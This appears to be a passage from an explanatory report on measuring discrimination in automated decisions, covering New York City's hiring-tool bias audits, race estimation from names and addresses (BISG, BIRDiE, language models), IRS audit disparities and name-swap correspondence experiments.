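Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The law firm Paul Hastings writes in *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* that the summary must still give the group's applicant numbers, and the National Law Review reports that the auditor must justify the omission. The exemption lets auditors avoid publishing ratios based on a handful of people, but a percentage is a poor cutoff because the number of people it exempts depends on the size of the applicant pool. Among 1,000 applicants,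 it exempts groups of fewer than 20 people, but among 100,000 it exempts groups of almost 2,000, which is plenty for a reliable rate.

The exemption can keep a low ratio out of an audit, as the sample audit in the city's rule shows. The tool advanced 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. This is the only ratio below 0.8 in the sample audit, and the auditor could have omitted it because these women were less than 1 percent of the applicants. It is weak evidence of a disparity, since advancing one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But in the real audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers omitted 20 percent of the ratios under this exemption, mostly for Indigenous groups.

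Employers may not infer people's race or sex to fill gaps in their data, so the audits depend on applicants' answers. If an employer has too little data for what the rule calls a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use other employers' data or "test data", which is any data that didn't come from real use of the tool. DCWP hasn't defined "statistically significant" or set standards for test data. An employer that never asks applicants about race or sex can therefore still obtain an audit.

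### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit that employers, software vendors and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. Of these audits, 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for well over half of them.

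At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. This figure makes low ratios seem more common than they are, because each audit contains many ratios (the city's sample has 23) and a single low one is enough for the audit to be counted. When the researchers treated the results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, 23 percent of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In a smaller, earlier collection, Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.8.

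Gerchick and colleagues found no low ratios when comparing groups by gender alone. In 41 percent of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The other 59 percent showed no clear pattern of which groups did better.

The source of the data was often a bigger problem than the ratios. Of the 44 reports, 75 percent used data from real applicants and 16 percent used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the other 9 percent. Some auditors who used test data generated applicants' scores at random, and in another case the test data gave every group the same selection rate. We can't learn from these audits how the tools treat real applicants.

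Real data can mislead too, because auditors may pool it from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time, even if the employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. Nine of them advance 50 of each, while the tenth sets a higher cut-off for a job that few women qualify for on paper, and advances 50 men and 30 women. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 0.96, and all ten can publish the pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

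Auditors also calculated the ratios inconsistently. The city's rule requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained at least one above 1. Most of these came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to compare against a group other than the one with the highest rate.

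### How much the missing answers could matter

To see how far missing answers could change the results, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have had. Let n be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of them whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, then

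s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the highest group's rate gives the limits for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 90 of the 200 applicants known to belong to a group, and the highest selection rate of any group is 0.50. The group's reported selection rate is 90/200, or 0.45, so its reported impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants didn't have a group recorded. If they all belong to this group, its true selection rate could be as low as 90/300, or 0.30, if none of them were selected, or as high as 190/300, or 0.63, if all of them were. The true impact ratio could therefore be anywhere between 0.60 and 1.27.

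In audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, 70 percent of the impact ratios were already below 0.8 or could have been on this calculation. For groups with very few known applicants, such as Native Hawaiians, the ratio could have taken almost any value even when little data was missing.

The lower limit is very unlikely to be the true value, because all 100 unknown applicants would have to belong to the same group and the tool would have to have rejected every one. The calculation also repeats this assumption for each group, although the same 100 people can't all be Black and all be Asian. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic and present the limits as a demonstration.

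They also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones. The share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 then fell to 28 percent. The research they reviewed suggested that people who withhold their race or sex probably differ from people who state it, so this lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools actually failed the four-fifths rule.

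Even a modest number of blanks can make a group's ratio uncertain. In the city's sample audit, the group is unknown for 250 people, about 9 percent of those the tool assessed. The reported ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If Black applicants made up the same share of the unknown group as of the known one, they would account for about 38 of the 250, and their ratio could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.94.

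### Narrowing the range

An employer can narrow this range with information it already has, because it knows which of the people who left the questions blank were selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate for these people, which Local Law 144 doesn't require. Suppose the tool selected 40 of the 100 unknown applicants in the earlier example and rejected 60. The group's rate is lowest if it includes all 60 rejected applicants and none of the 40 selected ones, which gives 90/260 and an impact ratio of 0.69. It is highest if it includes the 40 and none of the 60, which gives 130/240 and a ratio of 1.08. This information therefore narrows the range from 0.60–1.27 to 0.69–1.08.

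Both ranges assume that the applicants whose group is unknown don't change the comparison group's rate of 0.50, but they could. If the tool selected 100 of the 200 known members of the comparison group, and the 40 successful applicants whose group is unknown also belonged to it, the group's rate would rise to 140/240, or 0.58. The impact ratio could then be as low as 0.59, even though the employer knows every applicant's outcome.

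Outside data can limit how many of the unknown applicants plausibly belong to each group. Suppose nearly everyone answered in an earlier hiring round, and the results suggest that about 30 of the 100 unknown applicants belong to the group. With the comparison rate at 0.50 again, the ratio must lie between 0.78 and 1.04. If the employer also assumes that these 30 were selected at the same 40 percent rate as everyone else who didn't answer, the tool selected 102 of 230 people in the group and the ratio is 0.89. That figure is more useful than a range from 0.60 to 1.27, but it depends on two assumptions that could be wrong, so the employer should publish both assumptions with it.

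Census figures are a weaker source for this purpose, because the people who apply for a particular job seldom resemble the local population. An employer usually does better by individually contacting a random sample of the people who didn't answer, perhaps with a clearer explanation of who will see the data. If most of them reply, the employer learns directly how they differ from the people who answered the first time, but it learns little if most refuse again.

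### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers never published an audit. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. Only 18 of the employers posted an audit, and 13 posted a notice about their use of such a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 posted an audit. Gerchick and colleagues, who searched for more than a year, found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

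These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its recruiters give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is violating the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

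The audits that employers publish may be unusually favourable. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report in which two ratios were below 0.8, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results, since a discrimination lawsuit could cost them much more than the fines. So the set of published audits probably has the same fault as the data inside them, because whether a result is missing may depend on what it was.

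The city did little to find out. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the agency's commissioner, told the City Council that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described its approach as "education-first" and said it hadn't received a significant number of complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP may have received few complaints partly because they weren't getting through. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached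 DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so this review couldn't have found an employer that had unlawfully failed to publish one.

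DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, conducts these audits for employers. Those were arguably the most important recommendations, because applicants seldom know whether an employer has used a covered tool.

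Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in 2026, and the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to review their automated hiring tools. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still lists only the 2021 law and its original rule, which leave employers to judge whether they are covered.

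Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but does not require employers to audit such tools for bias. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants and employees when they use the tools, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Connecticut courts may consider evidence of bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to collect demographic data anyway.

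## Estimating race from names and addresses

New York City's law bars employers from guessing the race of applicants who leave the question blank, but many American organisations have to guess because they have no answers. Lenders generally aren't allowed to require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, doesn't ask taxpayers for theirs. The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

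### How BISG works

BISG combines two public tables from the US Census Bureau. One gives the racial make-up of people with each surname that occurs at least 100 times in the census. The other counts the residents of each area by race, which shows what share of each racial group lives there. An area can be as large as a county or as small as a city block.

Suppose that 60 percent of the people with a certain surname are white, 35 percent are Black and 5 percent belong to other groups. One of them lives in an area that is home to 2 of every 100,000 white Americans, 12 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 4 of every 100,000 others. BISG multiplies the two figures for each group, then divides each product by their total, which is 5.6:

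| | Share of people with the surname | Group members living in the area, per 100,000 | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 2 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Black | 0.35 | 12 | 4.2 | 75% |
| Other | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | 4% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is probably white. But a Black American is six times as likely as a white American to live in this area, and that outweighs the surname. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

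P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often false. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives the example of two counties, one where most Hispanic residents have surnames of Mexican origin and one where most have surnames of Cuban origin. BISG doesn't account for this difference, so it underestimates the chance that someone with a Cuban surname in the second county is Hispanic.

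A variant called BIFSG adds the first name. Suppose the person in the example has a first name that belongs to 4 of every 10,000 white Americans, 1 of every 10,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 10,000 others. Multiplying the products in the table by these figures gives 4.8, 4.2 and 0.4, so the probabilities become 51 percent white, 45 percent Black and 4 percent other. First names are especially useful for identifying Black Americans, who share many surnames with white Americans. BIFSG also assumes that, within each race, first names are unrelated to surnames and places.

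### From probabilities to a gap

An organisation can turn these probabilities into a gap between groups in two ways. It can set a cut-off, such as 80 percent, assign everyone above it to a group and leave out the rest. Or it can use a weighted estimator, which counts the person in the first example as 0.75 of a Black person and 0.21 of a white person. If p is a person's probability of belonging to a group and y is 1 for a favourable outcome and 0 otherwise, then

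estimated selection rate of the group = sum of (p × y) / sum of p

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows when each method goes wrong. Two of its examples involve a lender with 100 applicants in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. Suppose 70 of the applicants in the rich neighbourhood are white and 30 are Black, and the numbers are reversed in the poor one. An analyst who knows only the addresses gives everyone in the rich neighbourhood a 70 percent chance of being white. With a cut-off of 50 percent, the analyst counts them all as white and everyone in the poor neighbourhood as Black.

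The table shows the gap between white and Black approval rates, in percentage points, under four lending policies. The first two policies are from Chen and colleagues, and the other two extend their example.

| Lending policy | True gap | Cut-off | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich: approves 70% of white and 80% of Black applicants. Poor: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
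| Rich: approves 80% of white and 70% of Black applicants. Poor: 30% and 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Approves 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants in both | 20 | 8 | 3 |

The weighted estimator is exactly right under the first policy, because Black and white people within each neighbourhood are approved at the same rate. Under the last policy, where approval depends only on race, it misses almost all of the gap. It gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same weights, whatever their race, and the two neighbourhoods have similar overall approval rates (54 and 46 percent).

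Chen and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated rate, in a large sample, is

error = −(average covariance of membership and outcome among people with the same name and address) / (the group's share of the population)

The weighted estimator is wrong when outcomes vary with race among people who were given the same probability. It understates the gap if Black people do worse than white people with the same probability, and overstates it if they do better. The method therefore tends to hide cases where otherwise similar neighbours are treated differently because of their race, which is a serious weakness in a check for discrimination.

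The cut-off method has two sources of error. It puts some people in the wrong group, and it misses some of the group's members. The formula in *Fairness Under Unawareness* simplifies to

error = w × d₁ − m × d₂

Here w is the share of people assigned to a group who don't belong to it, and d₁ is how much better they fare than the correctly assigned members. The cut-off misses a share m of the group's members, who fare better than the correctly assigned members by d₂. Under the first policy, the cut-off misses the 30 percent of Black applicants who live in the rich neighbourhood. They all get loans, while the correctly assigned Black applicants get none, so the estimated Black approval rate is 30 points too low. The estimated white rate is 30 points too high for the same reason.

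The researchers checked which errors occur in practice using about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included the applicants' stated race. The public data have no names, so the researchers estimated race from the neighbourhood alone. The cut-off method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mainly because it missed Black and Hispanic people in more mixed areas, who got loans more often than those elsewhere. The weighted estimator understated the gaps.

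Raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 percent increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 percent and made the overstatement larger. The lower cut-off did better only because its errors partly cancelled out, which might not happen with other data.

Chasalow and colleagues, by contrast, prove that assigning people to their most likely race shrinks the measured gap. The two results are compatible because the overstatement in the mortgage data came from comparing areas with different incomes. The proof compares people within a single area and assumes that, among those of the same race, names have no effect on outcomes.

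Cut-offs also distort estimates of group size. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned Florida voters to their most likely race, they overestimated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced the errors to underestimates of 1.4 and 0.8 points, respectively.

### Bounding and correcting the error

Kallus, Mao and Zhou proposed calculating every gap that is consistent with the data, without assuming anything about how race and outcomes are related among people with the same probability. Under the third lending policy, 77 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood get loans. Of those 100 applicants, 30 are Black and 70 are white, so between 7 and 30 of the loans go to Black applicants. In the poor neighbourhood, 23 people get loans, and any number of them could be Black. The overall Black approval rate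 is therefore between 7 and 53 percent, and the white rate is between 93 and 47 percent. The gap could be anything from 86 points in favour of white applicants to 6 points in favour of Black applicants.

These bounds are safe but often too wide to be useful. They are narrow when most probabilities are close to 0 or 100 percent, or when nearly everyone with the same probability has the same outcome. Under the first policy, for example, they shrink to exactly 40 points.

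A narrower answer requires an assumption, such as the one used by BIRDiE, a correction that McCartan and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023). BIRDiE assumes that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Any difference in outcomes between surnames in one neighbourhood must then come from differences in the surnames' racial make-up.

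Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 80 percent of the people with one surname are Black and 44 percent of them get loans. Of the people with another surname, 20 percent are Black and 56 percent get loans. Everyone else is white. If B and W are the approval rates of Black and white people, then

0.8B + 0.2W = 0.44

0.2B + 0.8W = 0.56

The solution is B = 0.40 and W = 0.60, a gap of 20 points. If the two surnames were equally common, the weighted estimator would give a gap of 7 points.

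A regression of outcomes on probabilities does much the same thing. It fits a straight line to the data and uses it to estimate the approval rates at probabilities of 0 and 100 percent. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) uses mortgage data to illustrate that a simple version of BIRDiE and ordinary regression behave alike in large samples. It also tries estimating race from the surname alone, which is less precise but makes the assumption easier to accept, since a person's address is more likely than their surname to be related to credit approval for reasons other than race.

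McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record, and it was substantially more accurate than existing estimators. They then applied it to tax data and found that Black and Hispanic taxpayers claimed the mortgage interest deduction much less often than white and Asian taxpayers. Differences in home ownership didn't fully explain this gap.

The correction can overestimate gaps when its assumption is wrong. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, used it without allowing for differences between places, and the estimated racial gaps in voter turnout and in living in a higher-income area were too large. For party registration, which depends less on place, BIRDiE was the most accurate method compared.

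An AI system that reacts to names also breaks the assumption. In the hiring example from the second section, half of the Black applicants and 5 percent of the white applicants had names that people read as Black, and the true gap by self-identified race was 9 points. With equal numbers of Black and white applicants, an applicant with such a name has a 91 percent chance of being Black, and any other applicant has a 34 percent chance. The weighted estimator gives exactly 9 points, because the tool treats everyone with the same kind of name alike, while regression gives 35 points. Choosing between the two methods therefore requires some idea of what the system responds to.

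### Racial gaps in tax audits

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used both estimators to examine whom the IRS audits. They had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,627 audits of them. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black with BIFSG, using first names from mortgage applications, surnames from the 2010 census and neighbourhoods of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They had all three pieces of information for 73 percent of the returns and used whatever was available for the rest.

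The weighted estimator put the audit rate at 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. Elzayn and colleagues show how each estimate relates to the true gap in a large sample. Let Y be 1 if the IRS audits a person, B be 1 if the person is Black, and b be the estimated probability of being Black. If the probabilities are accurate, then

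weighted gap = true gap − (average covariance of Y and B among people with the same b) / (variance of B)

regression gap = true gap + (average covariance of Y and b among people of the same race) / (variance of b)

If both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate is too high, so the true gap is between them. If both are negative, the weighted estimate is too high and the regression estimate is too low, so the true gap is still between them. If one is positive and the other negative, both estimates are off in the same direction, and the true gap can be outside the range.

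To find the signs of the two covariances, the researchers needed some taxpayers whose race was known. Treasury economists matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, many of which include the voter's stated race. In these records, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. Within each race, it also audited people more often if their names and addresses suggested that they were Black. Both covariances were therefore positive.

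The researchers concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. This range is valid only if the pattern in North Carolina holds nationally, but voter records from six other states gave similar results. Bounds calculated with the method of Kallus, Mao and Zhou, which doesn't require such evidence, couldn't show which group the IRS audited more.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to working people with low or moderate incomes. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, a gap of roughly 2 to 3 percentage points. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the estimated gap was 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. Audits of claimants can cause them hardship because about two-thirds of these audits begin before the IRS has paid the refund, which it then withholds.

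The IRS selected most of these audits automatically and didn't use race as an input. Among claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, it still audited Black claimants more often.

To look for the cause, the researchers simulated different ways of choosing claimants to audit. They used 71,878 audits of randomly selected returns, which show what the IRS would find if it didn't choose which returns to audit. Selecting people who had probably claimed too much in credits led to more audits of Black claimants, but selecting those who owed the most unpaid tax of any kind led to fewer audits of Black claimants than of others.

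This is because the claimants who underpaid the most tended to be people hiding business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often broke the rules on who may claim a child, which increased the credit they overclaimed. The IRS says publicly that its main program for auditing claimants looks for overclaimed credits. As with the hospital algorithm, much of the disparity came from the choice of target. Auditing the same number of claimants for total unpaid tax would recover more money, but each audit would cost more.

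The choice of target probably explains only part of the gap, which was larger than differences in overclaiming would imply. The researchers also found some evidence that the information available to the model predicted overclaiming differently for Black taxpayers than for others.

In May 2023, after an early version of the study appeared, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may face higher audit rates. That September he said the agency would substantially reduce audits by mail focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other credits.

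### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers can test these methods directly on voter files from several southern states, which record voters' own answers about race. Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, and assigned each person to the most likely group. The table shows the percentage of each group that the methods identified correctly, with Florida first and North Carolina second. The figures for surname and county come from Dasanaike (2026), *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, and the others from the later paper on pre-trained models.

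| | BISG with surname and county | BISG with first and middle names added | Gemini 3.0 Flash, a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8 / 85.0 | 91.5 / 92.9 | 88.4 / 84.4 |
| Black | 48.8 / 53.1 | 67.0 / 65.2 | 81.7 / 80.0 |
| Hispanic | 88.8 / 77.0 | 93.1 / 81.2 | 92.3 / 84.9 |
| Asian | 48.5 / 60.5 | 60.4 / 74.4 | 72.8 / 84.5 |

Ordinary BISG identified only about half of the Black voters. Adding first and middle names helped considerably, but the method still missed about a third of the Black voters. Counties are large and often racially mixed, so smaller areas may give better results. These figures come from assigning each voter to a single group, and a method that often picks the wrong group can still give useful probabilities.

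Dasanaike found that in North Carolina, BISG misclassified about 40 percent of Black voters in the lowest-income neighbourhoods and more than 65 percent in the highest-income ones. Since many Black and white Americans have the same surnames, the method relies heavily on addresses to tell them apart. It is therefore likely to classify a Black lawyer named Johnson who lives in a mostly white suburb as white. If applicants like her get better results from a lending tool than other Black applicants do, misclassifying them makes the average outcome for Black applicants look worse than it is.

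Changing surnames at marriage can also cause errors. If a Korean American woman whose surname clearly suggests her race takes her husband's surname, Miller, her new name suggests she is white. Her husband's estimate doesn't change, so an audit of race and sex together could have more errors for women than for men. Adding first names only partly solves this, because many Asian Americans have first names that are common among white Americans.

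People of mixed race are also hard to identify. The census tables include a category for them, but few surnames or neighbourhoods are distinctively mixed, so that category is seldom anyone's most likely one. Analysts then have to decide which group to count them in. Elzayn and colleagues treated multiracial people as not Black, which the hospital study did not do.

When a surname is too rare to appear in the census table, BISG must rely on the person's address alone. A newly arrived immigrant with such a surname gets an estimate that reflects only the racial makeup of the neighbourhood.

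### Language models

Language models can guess race from a full name because their training text mentions many people's names alongside their backgrounds. Dasanaike asked models to classify each voter by race, given a name and a county. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 83.8 percent of the Florida sample, compared with 78.0 percent for BISG with first and middle names. The improvement was largest for Black and Asian voters.

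The models had probably not just memorised voter files. Their advantage held in Alabama and South Carolina, whose files have never been posted publicly, and they were accurate for people who registered after the models' training data ended.

A newer or more capable model isn't necessarily better at estimating race. Dasanaike tested 35 models in four states, and 30 beat ordinary BISG in all four. But at the lowest reasoning setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version of BISG that includes first and middle names in every state. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73 percent of voters correctly with reasoning switched off, but only 33 percent with reasoning set to high, when it labelled 91 percent of the sample as white. An organisation would need to test its chosen model and settings on people whose race it knows.

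The models also reduced the error linked to neighbourhood income. In North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, their tendency to label Black voters in richer areas as white was nearly half as strong as BISG's. They brought no such improvement for Hispanic voters, because those with white-sounding names tend to live in wealthier neighbourhoods.

A language model asked for a category gives a label instead of a probability. This is the main drawback for measuring gaps, because it brings back the problems of the cut-off method. Some models provide probabilities, but GPT-4o's were overconfident, with an average error of 0.16 compared with 0.10 for BISG. Dasanaike reduced the error to 0.03 by training a small statistical model on labels from a language model.

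Even good probabilities didn't guarantee good estimates of gaps. Dasanaike used the small model to calculate ranges for racial gaps in turnout and neighbourhood income, and the ranges contained the true gap in only 5 of 12 cases. For party registration, the ranges missed the true gap in all 6 cases. The ranges accounted for uncertainty about each person's race but not for systematic mistakes in the model.

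### Outside the United States

BISG rarely works in other countries because few of them publish both a table of surnames by ethnic group and counts of each group by area. France publishes neither, because its official statistics don't record race. The American tables are a poor substitute, because the same surname can suggest different ethnic backgrounds in different places. A Londoner named Khan and a Californian named Khan may belong to different communities, and putting both in the American category "Asian" would give little information about either.

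Chasalow and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the surname table. They ask a language model for lists of surnames typical of each group, then compare how common those names are in areas with different racial makeups. Suppose that 10 percent of the people in one area and 50 percent in another are Asian. If 7 percent of people in the first area and 19 percent in the second have a name on the Asian list, then about 34 percent of Asian people and 4 percent of others have listed names, assuming these two rates are the same in both areas. The full method groups similar names, so it can also use names that aren't on any list.

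In tests on American voters, this worked nearly as well as BISG for white voters but less well for Black and Asian voters. The language model's list of Asian surnames was especially inaccurate, since only 17 percent of the Floridians with a name on it were Asian. The list included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

Language models can also guess a person's group directly, but their accuracy depends on how clearly names in a given country indicate it. In Lebanon, where the voter file records religious sect, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified 97 percent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34 percent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. In India, it chose the correct one of four official caste categories for 75 percent of people in land records from Bihar and 58 percent of village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names indicate caste less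 often.

### Lenders, insurers and regulators

BISG came out of research on unequal health care, and the National Academy of Medicine recommends it for cases where patients' race is missing. Its most contentious use has been in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces federal fair-lending law, used it in a case that cost the car lender Ally Financial $98 million in 2013. Critics argued that BISG exaggerated racial gaps, and the dispute prompted Chen and colleagues to work out when that happens. They found that the error depends on the estimator and on how outcomes vary within and between neighbourhoods, so BISG exaggerates gaps in some cases but not in others.

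Insurers seldom have data on customers' race either. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, and in 2023 its insurance regulator proposed that life insurers use BIFSG to test for racial gaps in their decisions. Technology companies use these methods too. Meta uses BISG to check who sees its advertisements, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses BISG probabilities to calculate weighted averages of encrypted results from its AI systems.

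Federal regulators have become much less interested in the gaps that BISG measures. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from its rules on equal access to credit. Neither step prohibited lenders from using BISG to check their own decisions. Some states still bring disparate-impact cases. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle several claims, including one that its automated lending produced racial disparities.

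## Experiments that change only the name or the stated group

Researchers can test whether a name affects a decision by assigning names at random to invented applicants. A gap between real applicants can have many causes, but random assignment isolates the effect of the name because applicants with Black-sounding and white-sounding names then have the same qualifications on average. Sociologists and economists call this a correspondence experiment. The version for AI systems, the name-swap test, changes only the name or another sign of group membership and keeps the rest of the input the same.

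### Invented job applicants

Researchers once tested employers mainly by sending pairs of actors to interviews. The actors never matched perfectly, and they knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. Written applications avoid both problems.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers (*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, 2004). They chose first names that were much more common in one racial group, according to Massachusetts birth records. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people didn't recognise as Black. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one résumé in each pair had a Black-sounding name.

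Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white-sounding name increased callbacks by as much as about eight extra years of experience did. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate for white-sounding names from 8.5 to about 10.8 percent. For Black-sounding names, the rate rose only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

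Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large American firms. They applied for up to 125 jobs at each firm, each in a different county, and usually sent eight applications per job, half of them with Black-sounding names. This gave them enough data to estimate a gap for each firm.

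Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0 percent of those with Black-sounding names. The impact ratio is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though differences in qualifications can't explain the gap.

Results also differed widely between firms. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 firms discriminated against Black applicants. Their method should be wrong about roughly one of the 23. Men and women received the same number of contacts on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

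### Names suggest class as well as race

An employer can infer something about an applicant's family background, as well as their race, from their name. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York birth records to find names that were similarly associated with Black children but differed by class. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92 percent of the boys given the name had Black mothers, but 13 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57 percent of those who chose Jabari.

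Gaddis then asked 7,881 people what race they associated with various names. They recognised Black names as Black 92 percent of the time for names that the least educated mothers typically gave, and 60 percent of the time for names that the most educated typically gave. On average, people recognised 82.5 percent of the Black first names as Black with a typically Black surname, and 66.5 percent with a typically white one.

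The measured gap shrinks when people often miss the race a name is meant to signal, just as it did when applicants were grouped by self-identified race in the earlier hiring example. If a recruiter's callback rates for white and Black applicants differ by 10 points and she takes unrecognised Black names for white ones, the measured gap is 9.2 points when she recognises 92 percent of the Black names and 6 points when she recognises 60 percent. Using the clearest names reduces this problem, but they also tend to be the ones most associated with less educated parents, so some of the measured gap could be a reaction to class.

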